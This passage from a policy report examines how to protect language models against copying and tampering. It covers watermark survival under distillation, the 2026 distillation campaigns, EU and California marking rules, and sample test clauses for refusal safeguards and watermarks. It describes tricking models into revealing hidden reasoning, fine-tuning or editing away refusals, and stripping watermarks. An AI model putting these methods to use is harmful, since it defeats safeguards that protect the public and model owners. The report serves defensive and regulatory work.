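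where m comes from the mark and k from the knowledge. Pan and colleagues compared 1,000 passages that all ended in "the". The changes due to the mark were very similar across passages, while those due to knowledge varied widely. When they averaged over the passages, the knowledge mostly cancelled out and the mark remained, so they could correct for the mark with little effect on the rest.

Pan and colleagues' own figures show a trace of the watermark after a removal they call thorough. With correction while writing, the chance of unmarked text scoring as high fell from 9.9% at 10,000 tokens to 3.4% at 20,000 and 1.2% at 30,000. The corresponding z-scores of 1.29, 1.83 and 2.24 grow with the square root of the length, as they would if a weak mark remained. If the trend continued, 120,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 4.5, which unmarked text reaches about four times in a million. A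 copier could correct more strongly, but would struggle to tell when to stop without the key. The figures for guided paraphrasing show no such trend.

Copying several models at once also weakens each one's watermark. When half of the student's data came from a teacher watermarked with KGW and half from one watermarked with SynthID, the chance of a false match rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for KGW and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID. With more teachers, all using KGW with different keys, detection became even harder and the student performed just as well. These experiments used one small teacher model and students with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the models that companies now copy.

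### Marks in conversational habits

One response to these results is to use a habit larger than word choice as the mark. Yang and colleagues gave a teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose or situation. They trained student models from three families on about 3,000 of its answers, then had another model check for the habit in answers to 561 new questions. The teacher showed it in 90.9% of its answers. The table gives percentages, averaged over three training runs.

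| Student | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on marked answers | Share of the teacher's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 80.9 | 88.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.7 | 73.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.7 | 41.1 | 45.2 |

A question after almost every answer would be tiresome, so the researchers also tried marking only about a fifth of the answers. The student models showed the habit in 16% to 32% of their answers, far above the rates without marking. A less obvious habit, brief advice phrased around the user's goal, appeared in 7% to 12%. In a study with 20 people, average ratings of marked and unmarked chatbots differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The study tested habits in 20% and 50% of answers, so it doesn't show that users would accept the version with the highest transfer rates.

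Yang and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, but only of the users' questions, and left rewriting of the teacher's answers to future work. This is a serious gap, because a copier in the experiments by Pan and colleagues would paraphrase the answers. A copier who reads a sample of answers could also notice the closing questions and delete them.

The habit is weaker evidence of copying than a watermark with a key. Many developers might train a chatbot to ask follow-up questions for their own reasons, and there is no formula for how often a model not trained on the owner's answers would match. An owner would have to compare the suspected copy with many unrelated chatbots, not just with students trained on unmarked answers.

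### A mark for each output of a classifier

Karim and colleagues' TwinMark covers teachers that expose features as well as class scores. A secret key determines 64 bits, which the owner writes into both outputs. For the feature mark, the owner trains the teacher so that the sign of

s_k = average over x of u(x)ᵀ W_k u(x)

gives bit k, where u(x) is the list of features for image x, scaled to length 1, and W_k is a matrix that the key generates. A student that reproduces the features approximately also reproduces these averages. For the other mark, the owner adds a small pattern to the class scores, with signs that depend on the class, and reads it from the average scores within each class.

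An unmarked model should match each bit half the time, so its chance of matching 46 or more of the 64 is below 1 in 2,000. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, students that imitated the features matched about 62 bits on average, and students that imitated the scores matched about 57. The test detected the relevant mark in all ten students of each kind. Marking lowered the teacher's accuracy from 62.6% to 61.4%.

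The feature mark has a partial guarantee. If the student's features for an image lie at distance d from the teacher's, that image's contribution to s_k changes by at most 2d. A bit therefore survives if its score in the teacher exceeds the largest possible change in the average. This simple bound was too loose to guarantee any bits. A tighter bound, which accounts for errors on different images cancelling out, guaranteed 50 to 60 of the 64 bits in every student that had imitated the features. The owner needs the student's features to calculate it, so the owner can use it to explain why a mark survived but not to guarantee beforehand that one will.

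Four of the five removal methods erased the score mark from every student, but all five lowered the students' accuracy by at least 11 points. Unmarked students lost about as much, so the methods themselves caused the drop, and a gentler one might remove the mark with less loss of accuracy. The feature mark survived all five methods, but rotating the features a model returns hid it completely without changing the model's accuracy.

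TwinMark's score mark needs the full list of class scores, and Karim and colleagues exclude services that return only a label or the top few scores. A chatbot that returns only text does not expose class scores, so the method does not apply to it directly.

### Making answers less useful for training

A developer can also try to make the answers poor training material. Yang and colleagues list several methods that change the original model's word probabilities, modify its last layer, or rewrite the reasoning it shows. Ordinary users receive the same altered text as copiers, so a defence that lowers the quality of the answers also makes the product worse for them. Yang and colleagues also note that copiers can weaken the signals in such text by rewriting it before training.

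Hiding the reasoning is less damaging because most users mainly want the final answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable for training a student model. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI found that student models learned coding and defensive security better from a teacher's exact reasoning than from summaries of it. OpenAI therefore withholds the full reasoning, and copiers try to trick the model into revealing it. In the company's own tests, these attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer defences include scanning what the model sends to outside tools and discarding its earlier reasoning if someone edits the part of the conversation that came before that reasoning.

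O'Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so a user who can't see it may not notice until the agent has done damage. This seems a real drawback for businesses that run agents, but a smaller one for people who ask a chatbot occasional questions.

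Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent copier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

### The campaigns that laboratories reported in 2026

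Anthropic published the most detailed figures on distillation of its models. They all come from its own records.

| Reported in | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | – |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

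The June figures come from a letter to US lawmakers, as described by the legal affairs site Lawfare. The September figures come from reports by the US radio station WDEZ and the technology news site The Next Web. The periods covered for Alibaba overlap, so the totals may count some exchanges twice. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China since its February report.

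These campaigns were large compared with the research. The February total is 80 times the 200,000 answers that Pan and colleagues used. But each account could look ordinary. The June letter covers 45 days, and its figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across many customers, as with fine-tuning services.

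Some of the copying also involved people who didn't know about it. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as those of its Kimi model. Other laboratories bought conversation records from resellers, which often keep them without their users' consent.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for this link.

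China's commerce ministry called the accusations that several US agencies made against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September groundless, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Its spokesperson, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that companies used fake accounts and broke the terms of service. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

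Records of questions can show that someone collected answers, but not how much a particular model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (South China Morning Post, 2026) said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

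## How a standard for resistance could be written

Several laws now require AI companies to mark what their models generate and to make the marks hard to remove, but they don't specify how hard. The rules on safeguards against harmful use are even vaguer, although tests such as TamperBench show that a regulator could write a precise rule. The rule would have to state who attacks the model, what resources they have and which result counts as a failure.

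### What European law asks of a watermark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The marks and their detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers one way to comply. Six independent experts led its drafting, and signing is voluntary. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that companies can rely on the code, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

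Signatories have to mark pictures, sound, video and formatted documents with both a digitally signed label attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry a label, so it needs only the watermark, and very short texts are exempt. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, a company may restrict the detector for them to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and the police.

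Signatories to the code test reliability by measuring their detector's error rates on unaltered content, both their own marked output and other material, using samples that vary in length and subject. They test robustness by measuring the same error rates after ordinary processing, including compression, word replacement, cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning a picture. They must also consider deliberate attempts to copy, remove or alter a mark, but each company chooses which of these attacks are plausible for its product.

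The code calls for low error rates without setting a maximum, and it doesn't specify how heavy the compression or paraphrasing should be. Companies have to test before release and regularly afterwards, but they can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A company could therefore choose mild alterations and report an excellent detection rate. National authorities can review the tests and ask for more, so in practice the first pass marks may come from their decisions.

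Every alteration on the list is made to content that a model has already produced. No measure requires a company to check whether its watermark survives fine-tuning, pruning or merging of the model. The code encourages but does not require model developers to provide watermarking themselves. Its definition of model watermarking includes a mark that software adds while the model runs, so KGW would qualify, even though anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

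Open-weight models also fall partly outside the law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider of an open-source chatbot or image generator has the same marking duty as the provider of a commercial one. A developer who publishes only a model, without the rest of a working system, has no such duty, though the Commission encourages it to build in a mark. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but many small firms may have to add a watermark to a model that came without one.

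The guidelines also say that something is "technically feasible" if current technology can do it, regardless of what a particular company can afford, and that a company doesn't have to adopt research that is still experimental. Watermarks carried in a model's weights probably count as experimental, since a few hundred to a few thousand steps of ordinary training remove most of them. The law is therefore unlikely to require one for now, even from a company that has to mark its output.

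### California's wording, and the dates

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The original law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), required a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. This sounds stricter than "robust" but is no easier to test, because the difficulty depends on who is trying to remove the mark. An engineer may easily remove a mark that a photographer would find extraordinarily difficult to remove, and the photographer can do the same once the engineer publishes a tool.

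The law also required a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had disabled the system's hidden disclosure, according to law firm Morgan Lewis' August summary, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Revoking the licence makes further use unlawful but doesn't delete the customer's copy of the weights.

California has since amended the act. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users and extended the act to every generative system publicly accessible in the state. SB 1000 also changed the duties on detection, provenance and licensees. The earlier wording therefore shows the approach California took but may not match the current text.

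| Date | Place | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Marking and detection duties for new systems |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Hidden disclosures and free detection tools for large providers |
| 30 September 2026 | California | SB 1000, with immediate effect |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking and detection duties for systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems without the hidden disclosure |
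| 2 February 2027 | EU | Signatories of the code make their watermark detectors work together |

The January date could matter most for altered models, because the rule starting then covers the libraries from which people download them. A platform would have to stop offering an image generator whose disclosure has been stripped, but only if it knows about the change. Morgan Lewis lists providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but not hosting platforms, as liable to the penalty of $5,000 a day. In the EU, a company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

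### Rules and guidance on safeguards

The EU has a separate code of practice, from July 2025, for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, comes closer to addressing tampering. Signatories agree to use safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. But the chapter doesn't specify how many training steps, examples or attempts the measures must withstand. Its commitments on protecting weights from theft also end once the developer publishes the weights.

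Standards bodies have addressed related problems but have not set a pass mark for resistance. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in draft guidance in 2024 that a developer has few ways to undo a release once the weights are widely available. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, and the international body ISO has worked on guidance about security threats to AI systems. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, for standards on high-risk AI, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit. The drafters of the EU's watermark code acknowledge that watermarking still needs its own standards.

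In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that developers alone decide whether an open-weight model is safe to release. Even OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss, judged the results by its own internal framework. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A shared standard would at least make such decisions comparable.

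### The parts of a requirement

A testable requirement has seven parts, several of which are harder to choose than they look. It specifies the property to protect, the attacker's access and budget, the result that counts as a successful attack, the utility limit, the test method, the statistical confidence and the date the test result expires.

"Safe" is too broad a property to test. For a rule about refusals, evaluators have to check whether an altered model still refuses. The attacker's data matters more for a rule about missing knowledge, because evaluators have to measure how much an attacker must teach the model.

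A standard could set the attacker's budget in training steps or in money. Steps are easy to reproduce, but one step costs far more on a model with a trillion weights than on one with 8 billion, and a tester can make each step larger or smaller. Money is closer to what limits a real attacker, but prices change. A sensible rule would fix the number of steps, examples and tries, and require the tester to report the cost.

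TamperBench's utility limit ignores the damage that a defence itself does to the model. Comparing the attacked model with the original, undefended one would include that damage, but it could make the most harmful defence look the strongest. TAR, for example, had already lowered one model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. If an attack had to leave 90% of the original score, almost no attack on that model could count as successful. A rule therefore needs two limits, one on how much the defence may reduce the model's performance and another on how much the attack may reduce it.

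Existing tests handle confidence worse than any other part. If an attack works with probability p each time someone runs it, a tester who runs it 40 times will see no successes with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. At that rate, an attacker who also ran it 40 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Forty failures by the tester are therefore weak evidence that an attacker who makes as many attempts would fail.

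If the rule is to allow an attacker with k tries at most a 10% chance of success, and the tester wants 95% confidence of this, the number of failures the tester needs in a row is

N = k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4k.

For an attacker with ten tries, the tester would need 285 runs. That is practical for an edit that takes minutes, but not for a long fine-tuning run on a large model. For such runs, the standard would have to allow lower confidence or let the tester search for the best settings instead of repeating the same ones. Searching finds weaknesses faster but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

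### A sample clause for a safeguard

A clause for refusals in an open-weight model could read:

The tester has the weights and all published research on the defence. The tester runs the nine TamperBench attacks, with up to 1,350 examples, 1,024 training steps and 40 attempts for each fine-tuning attack. The tester also tries edits that erase refusal directions, both alone and combined with the other attacks. An altered model counts if it keeps at least 90% of the released model's MMLU-Pro score. The tester uses one set of requests to select the five most harmful of these models, then scores them with StrongREJECT on 300 other requests. The released model passes if each score, plus 0.09, is no higher than a ceiling of 0.5, and if the defence lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. The result expires after 12 months, or as soon as someone publishes an attack within this budget that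 raises a score above the ceiling.

The 0.09 covers the chance that the 300 requests happen to be ones the models answer less harmfully than usual. For m models and n requests, a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1 gives a margin of

√( ln(m/0.05) / 2n ),

which is 0.088 for five models and 300 requests. This assumes that the requests are an independent sample of the kind the rule is about. Selecting the models on separate requests prevents a lucky score from counting twice.

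A ceiling of 0.5 is lenient, since a model would reach it by answering half of all harmful requests perfectly and refusing the rest. All 21 models in TamperBench's main test, including the five with published defences, would still fail, because each scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. TAR, the best of the five, would also fail the limit on lost ability. The clause adds refusal edits that TamperBench didn't use, but adding attacks can't lower a model's highest score.

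The comparison isn't exact, because Hossain and colleagues chose the worst attempts and scored them on the same requests, but this would have to inflate a score by at least 0.24 to change any verdict. If the ceiling were raised to 0.7, all 21 would still fail. At 0.9, without the margin, ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would pass with no special defence, so their developers wouldn't have to do anything to meet the clause.

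If no model can pass, a regulator could instead require developers to test the model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed. It could also add an easier grade for fine-tuning services, based on TamperBench's weaker, 64-step attack. Qwen3-8B would fail this grade undefended but pass comfortably with a tuned version of Booster. The base version of Llama-3-8B with Booster would be right at the limit once the margin is added. The grade would be misleading for models with public weights, because nobody can limit an attacker to 64 steps.

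### A sample clause for a watermark

A watermark clause needs a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate, because a detector that flags everything would never miss a marked text. For a weight-carried watermark in text, it could read:

> The developer fixes the detector and its threshold before the test. The detector may flag at most 1% of 10,000 human-written texts, drawn from several subjects and including some by writers who use English as a second language. The tester runs the model with ordinary public software, quantises it to 4 bits, prunes half of its weights and, separately, fine-tunes all of its weights for 1,500 steps on ordinary text from each of three subjects. Each altered model writes 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, and the fine-tuned models' texts include some on the subject they were trained on. A change counts if the model keeps at least 90% of its general ability. The watermark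 passes if the detector flags at least 80% of the model's texts after each change that counts. The result expires after 12 months.

The requirement to use public software excludes watermarks such as KGW that depend on the developer's own program. Testing on the subject of the fine-tuning matters because a watermark fades fastest in text on that subject. The sample sizes limit the effect of chance on the result. With 1,000 texts, a measured detection rate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for the 100 texts that some studies use. Among 10,000 human texts, a true false-alarm rate of 1% would normally produce between 80 and 120 false alarms.

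OpenMark would fail this clause because its detection rate fell to 17% after 1,500 steps of training on mathematics. Its rate after quantisation, 79%, is close enough to the limit that it might pass a retest. Several current methods would probably pass without the fine-tuning condition, so a regulator could begin with compression alone and call the result "survives compression" rather than "robust".

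### Security games from cryptography

Cryptographers state security requirements as games between an attacker and a system, with exact rules for what the attacker can see and do. In March 2026, Villa, Kohno and colleagues applied this method to AI in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They describe a system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that uses it to answer a prompt. A rule φ determines whether an answer is acceptable, meaning both helpful and harmless. They call a system p-complete if it gives acceptable answers with probability at least p when nobody interferes.

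In the security game, a set of switches fixes the attacker's powers. The attacker may be able to see the model, question it, insert material into its training data or insert material into the text it reads while answering. The attacker wins if the answer breaks φ. Since a system makes mistakes without any attacker, Villa and colleagues subtract those:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If a model fails 2% of the time when no one attacks it and 10% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 8 percentage points. The system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

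The switches make hidden assumptions visible, and a standard could adopt them almost unchanged for attackers who only query the model. They fit tampering less well. In the game, an attacker can inspect the finished model, but the system still answers with the original, so the attacker cannot change the released weights and use the altered copy. The closest permitted move is inserting data into a round of training, and there the game rules out trivial wins, such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers and then asking it harmful questions is much the same, but a standard for open-weight models has to cover that attack.

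A game for tampering would need different moves:

1. The developer releases the weights θ.
2. The attacker, who knows θ and the defence, spends a budget B and produces new weights θ′.
3. The tester draws a harmful request that the attacker hasn't seen and puts it to θ′.
4. The attacker wins if the answer is harmful and U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 U(θ), where U is general ability.

The attacker's budget has to be a specific amount. In cryptography, an attacker is "efficient" if their work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out guessing a long key. Fine-tuning and training a model from scratch are both efficient in this sense, so no safeguard or watermark could meet a definition that allows every efficient attacker.

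Villa and colleagues also concede that nobody can write φ as a program, because helpfulness and harmlessness depend on people's judgement. A standard has to replace φ with a judge such as StrongREJECT, whose errors become part of the requirement. The sample clauses also cover only the attacks a tester runs, not every attacker that a game's rules allow. Only a certificate, meaning a proven minimum on the attacker's training time, could cover them all, and no one has one for language models.

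The main positive result is that a designer can combine a system that proposes answers with a separate one that filters them, and the pair is secure if both parts are. This supports the way companies protect models on their own servers. It doesn't apply to models with public weights, because an attacker can delete the filter.

### Attack ratings in Common Criteria

Evaluators under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, try to break a product and then rate how hard each successful attack was. They give points for five factors: the time the attack took, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the product required, the opportunity to access the product, and the equipment. On the general scale, an attack scoring up to 9 points is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high. A product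 that falls to a 14-point attack still counts as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers if no easier attack works.

The table applies this scale to three attacks on AI models. The ratings are illustrative because the scheme has no official guidance for this use.

| Factor | Removing refusals from open weights with ready-made software | Teaching an open-weight model missing knowledge | The same work on a closed model, after stealing the weights |
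|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 0 | 14 | 31 |

Publishing a model's weights sets two of the five factors to zero for every attacker, however good the defence. The other three factors are time, expertise and equipment, and ready-made software can reduce those to zero as well. A model doesn't qualify for even the lowest level if a layperson can remove its refusals in an afternoon.

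The ratings improve on a single budget because they give partial credit and let a buyer compare products, but they would need changes for AI. None of the five factors covers training data, which may be the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge. The points for equipment are also too coarse to distinguish a $50 job from a $50,000 one on the same type of rented server. And evaluators assign points by judgement, so two laboratories may disagree more than they would over a StrongREJECT score.

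The smart card scheme rates the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. A standard for open-weight models needs the same distinction, because once one attacker uploads a modified copy, others can use it without repeating the attack. To protect the public, the standard should therefore focus on the most capable attacker who is likely to share the result and give little weight to the average one.

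### Whether falling costs make any budget obsolete

The most serious objection to writing a budget into a standard is that the budget will soon be out of date. If attacks become cheaper by a factor of g every year, a safeguard must cost B × gᵗ dollars to remove at release if removal is still to cost B dollars after t years. Epoch AI has estimated that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level about threefold each year. Together, these trends would make g about 4.2. For removal to still cost $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 at release if only hardware improves, and about $741,000 if both trends apply.

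Current defences fall far short of either figure. At $3 an hour per processor, the fine-tuning attack that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models partly withstood costs about $100. Attackers also need less expertise of their own than before, since they can ask an AI agent to set up and run the training.

The factor of 4.2 probably overstates the problem for this purpose. The threefold gain concerns training a model from scratch, and nobody has shown that attacks on an existing model become cheaper at the same rate. A safeguard also only has to last until an equally capable model is available without it, or until defenders have repaired whatever the model could attack. For hacking, where open models follow closed ones by months, that might take a year or two. For biology it could take much longer, because the dangerous knowledge doesn't go out of date as software flaws do.

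Supporters can reply that a standard can change. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some fields, weights that only verified users could obtain. A committee could keep the test in steps and examples, and decide each year which grade a new release needs. Expiry dates would force developers to repeat the test against new attacks. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, which would be far too long here, but renewal is well established.

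The EU's rules already include a form of renewal, since companies must keep their marking methods up to date with the state of the art. But companies only have to keep pace with defences, and only as far as is feasible. If attackers pull ahead and no available watermark survives, companies only have to do whatever is still possible. A graded standard would instead record that the product no longer meets its grade.

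Renewal works less well for open weights than for other certified products. A bank can stop issuing a smart card that fails a new test and replace the old ones, but the developer of an open-weight model that fails can withdraw only its certificate, not the copies. Expiry still helps hosting platforms and businesses decide which models to offer or use, and it raises the requirement for the next release. It doesn't affect copies that an attacker already has, so the grade for an open-weight release should allow for the attacks expected over the whole period in which the model could do serious harm. On present evidence, no published defence would reach that grade for a model that has the dangerous knowledge, so a regulator would have to restrict the weights or accept the risk from a model stripped of its safeguards.
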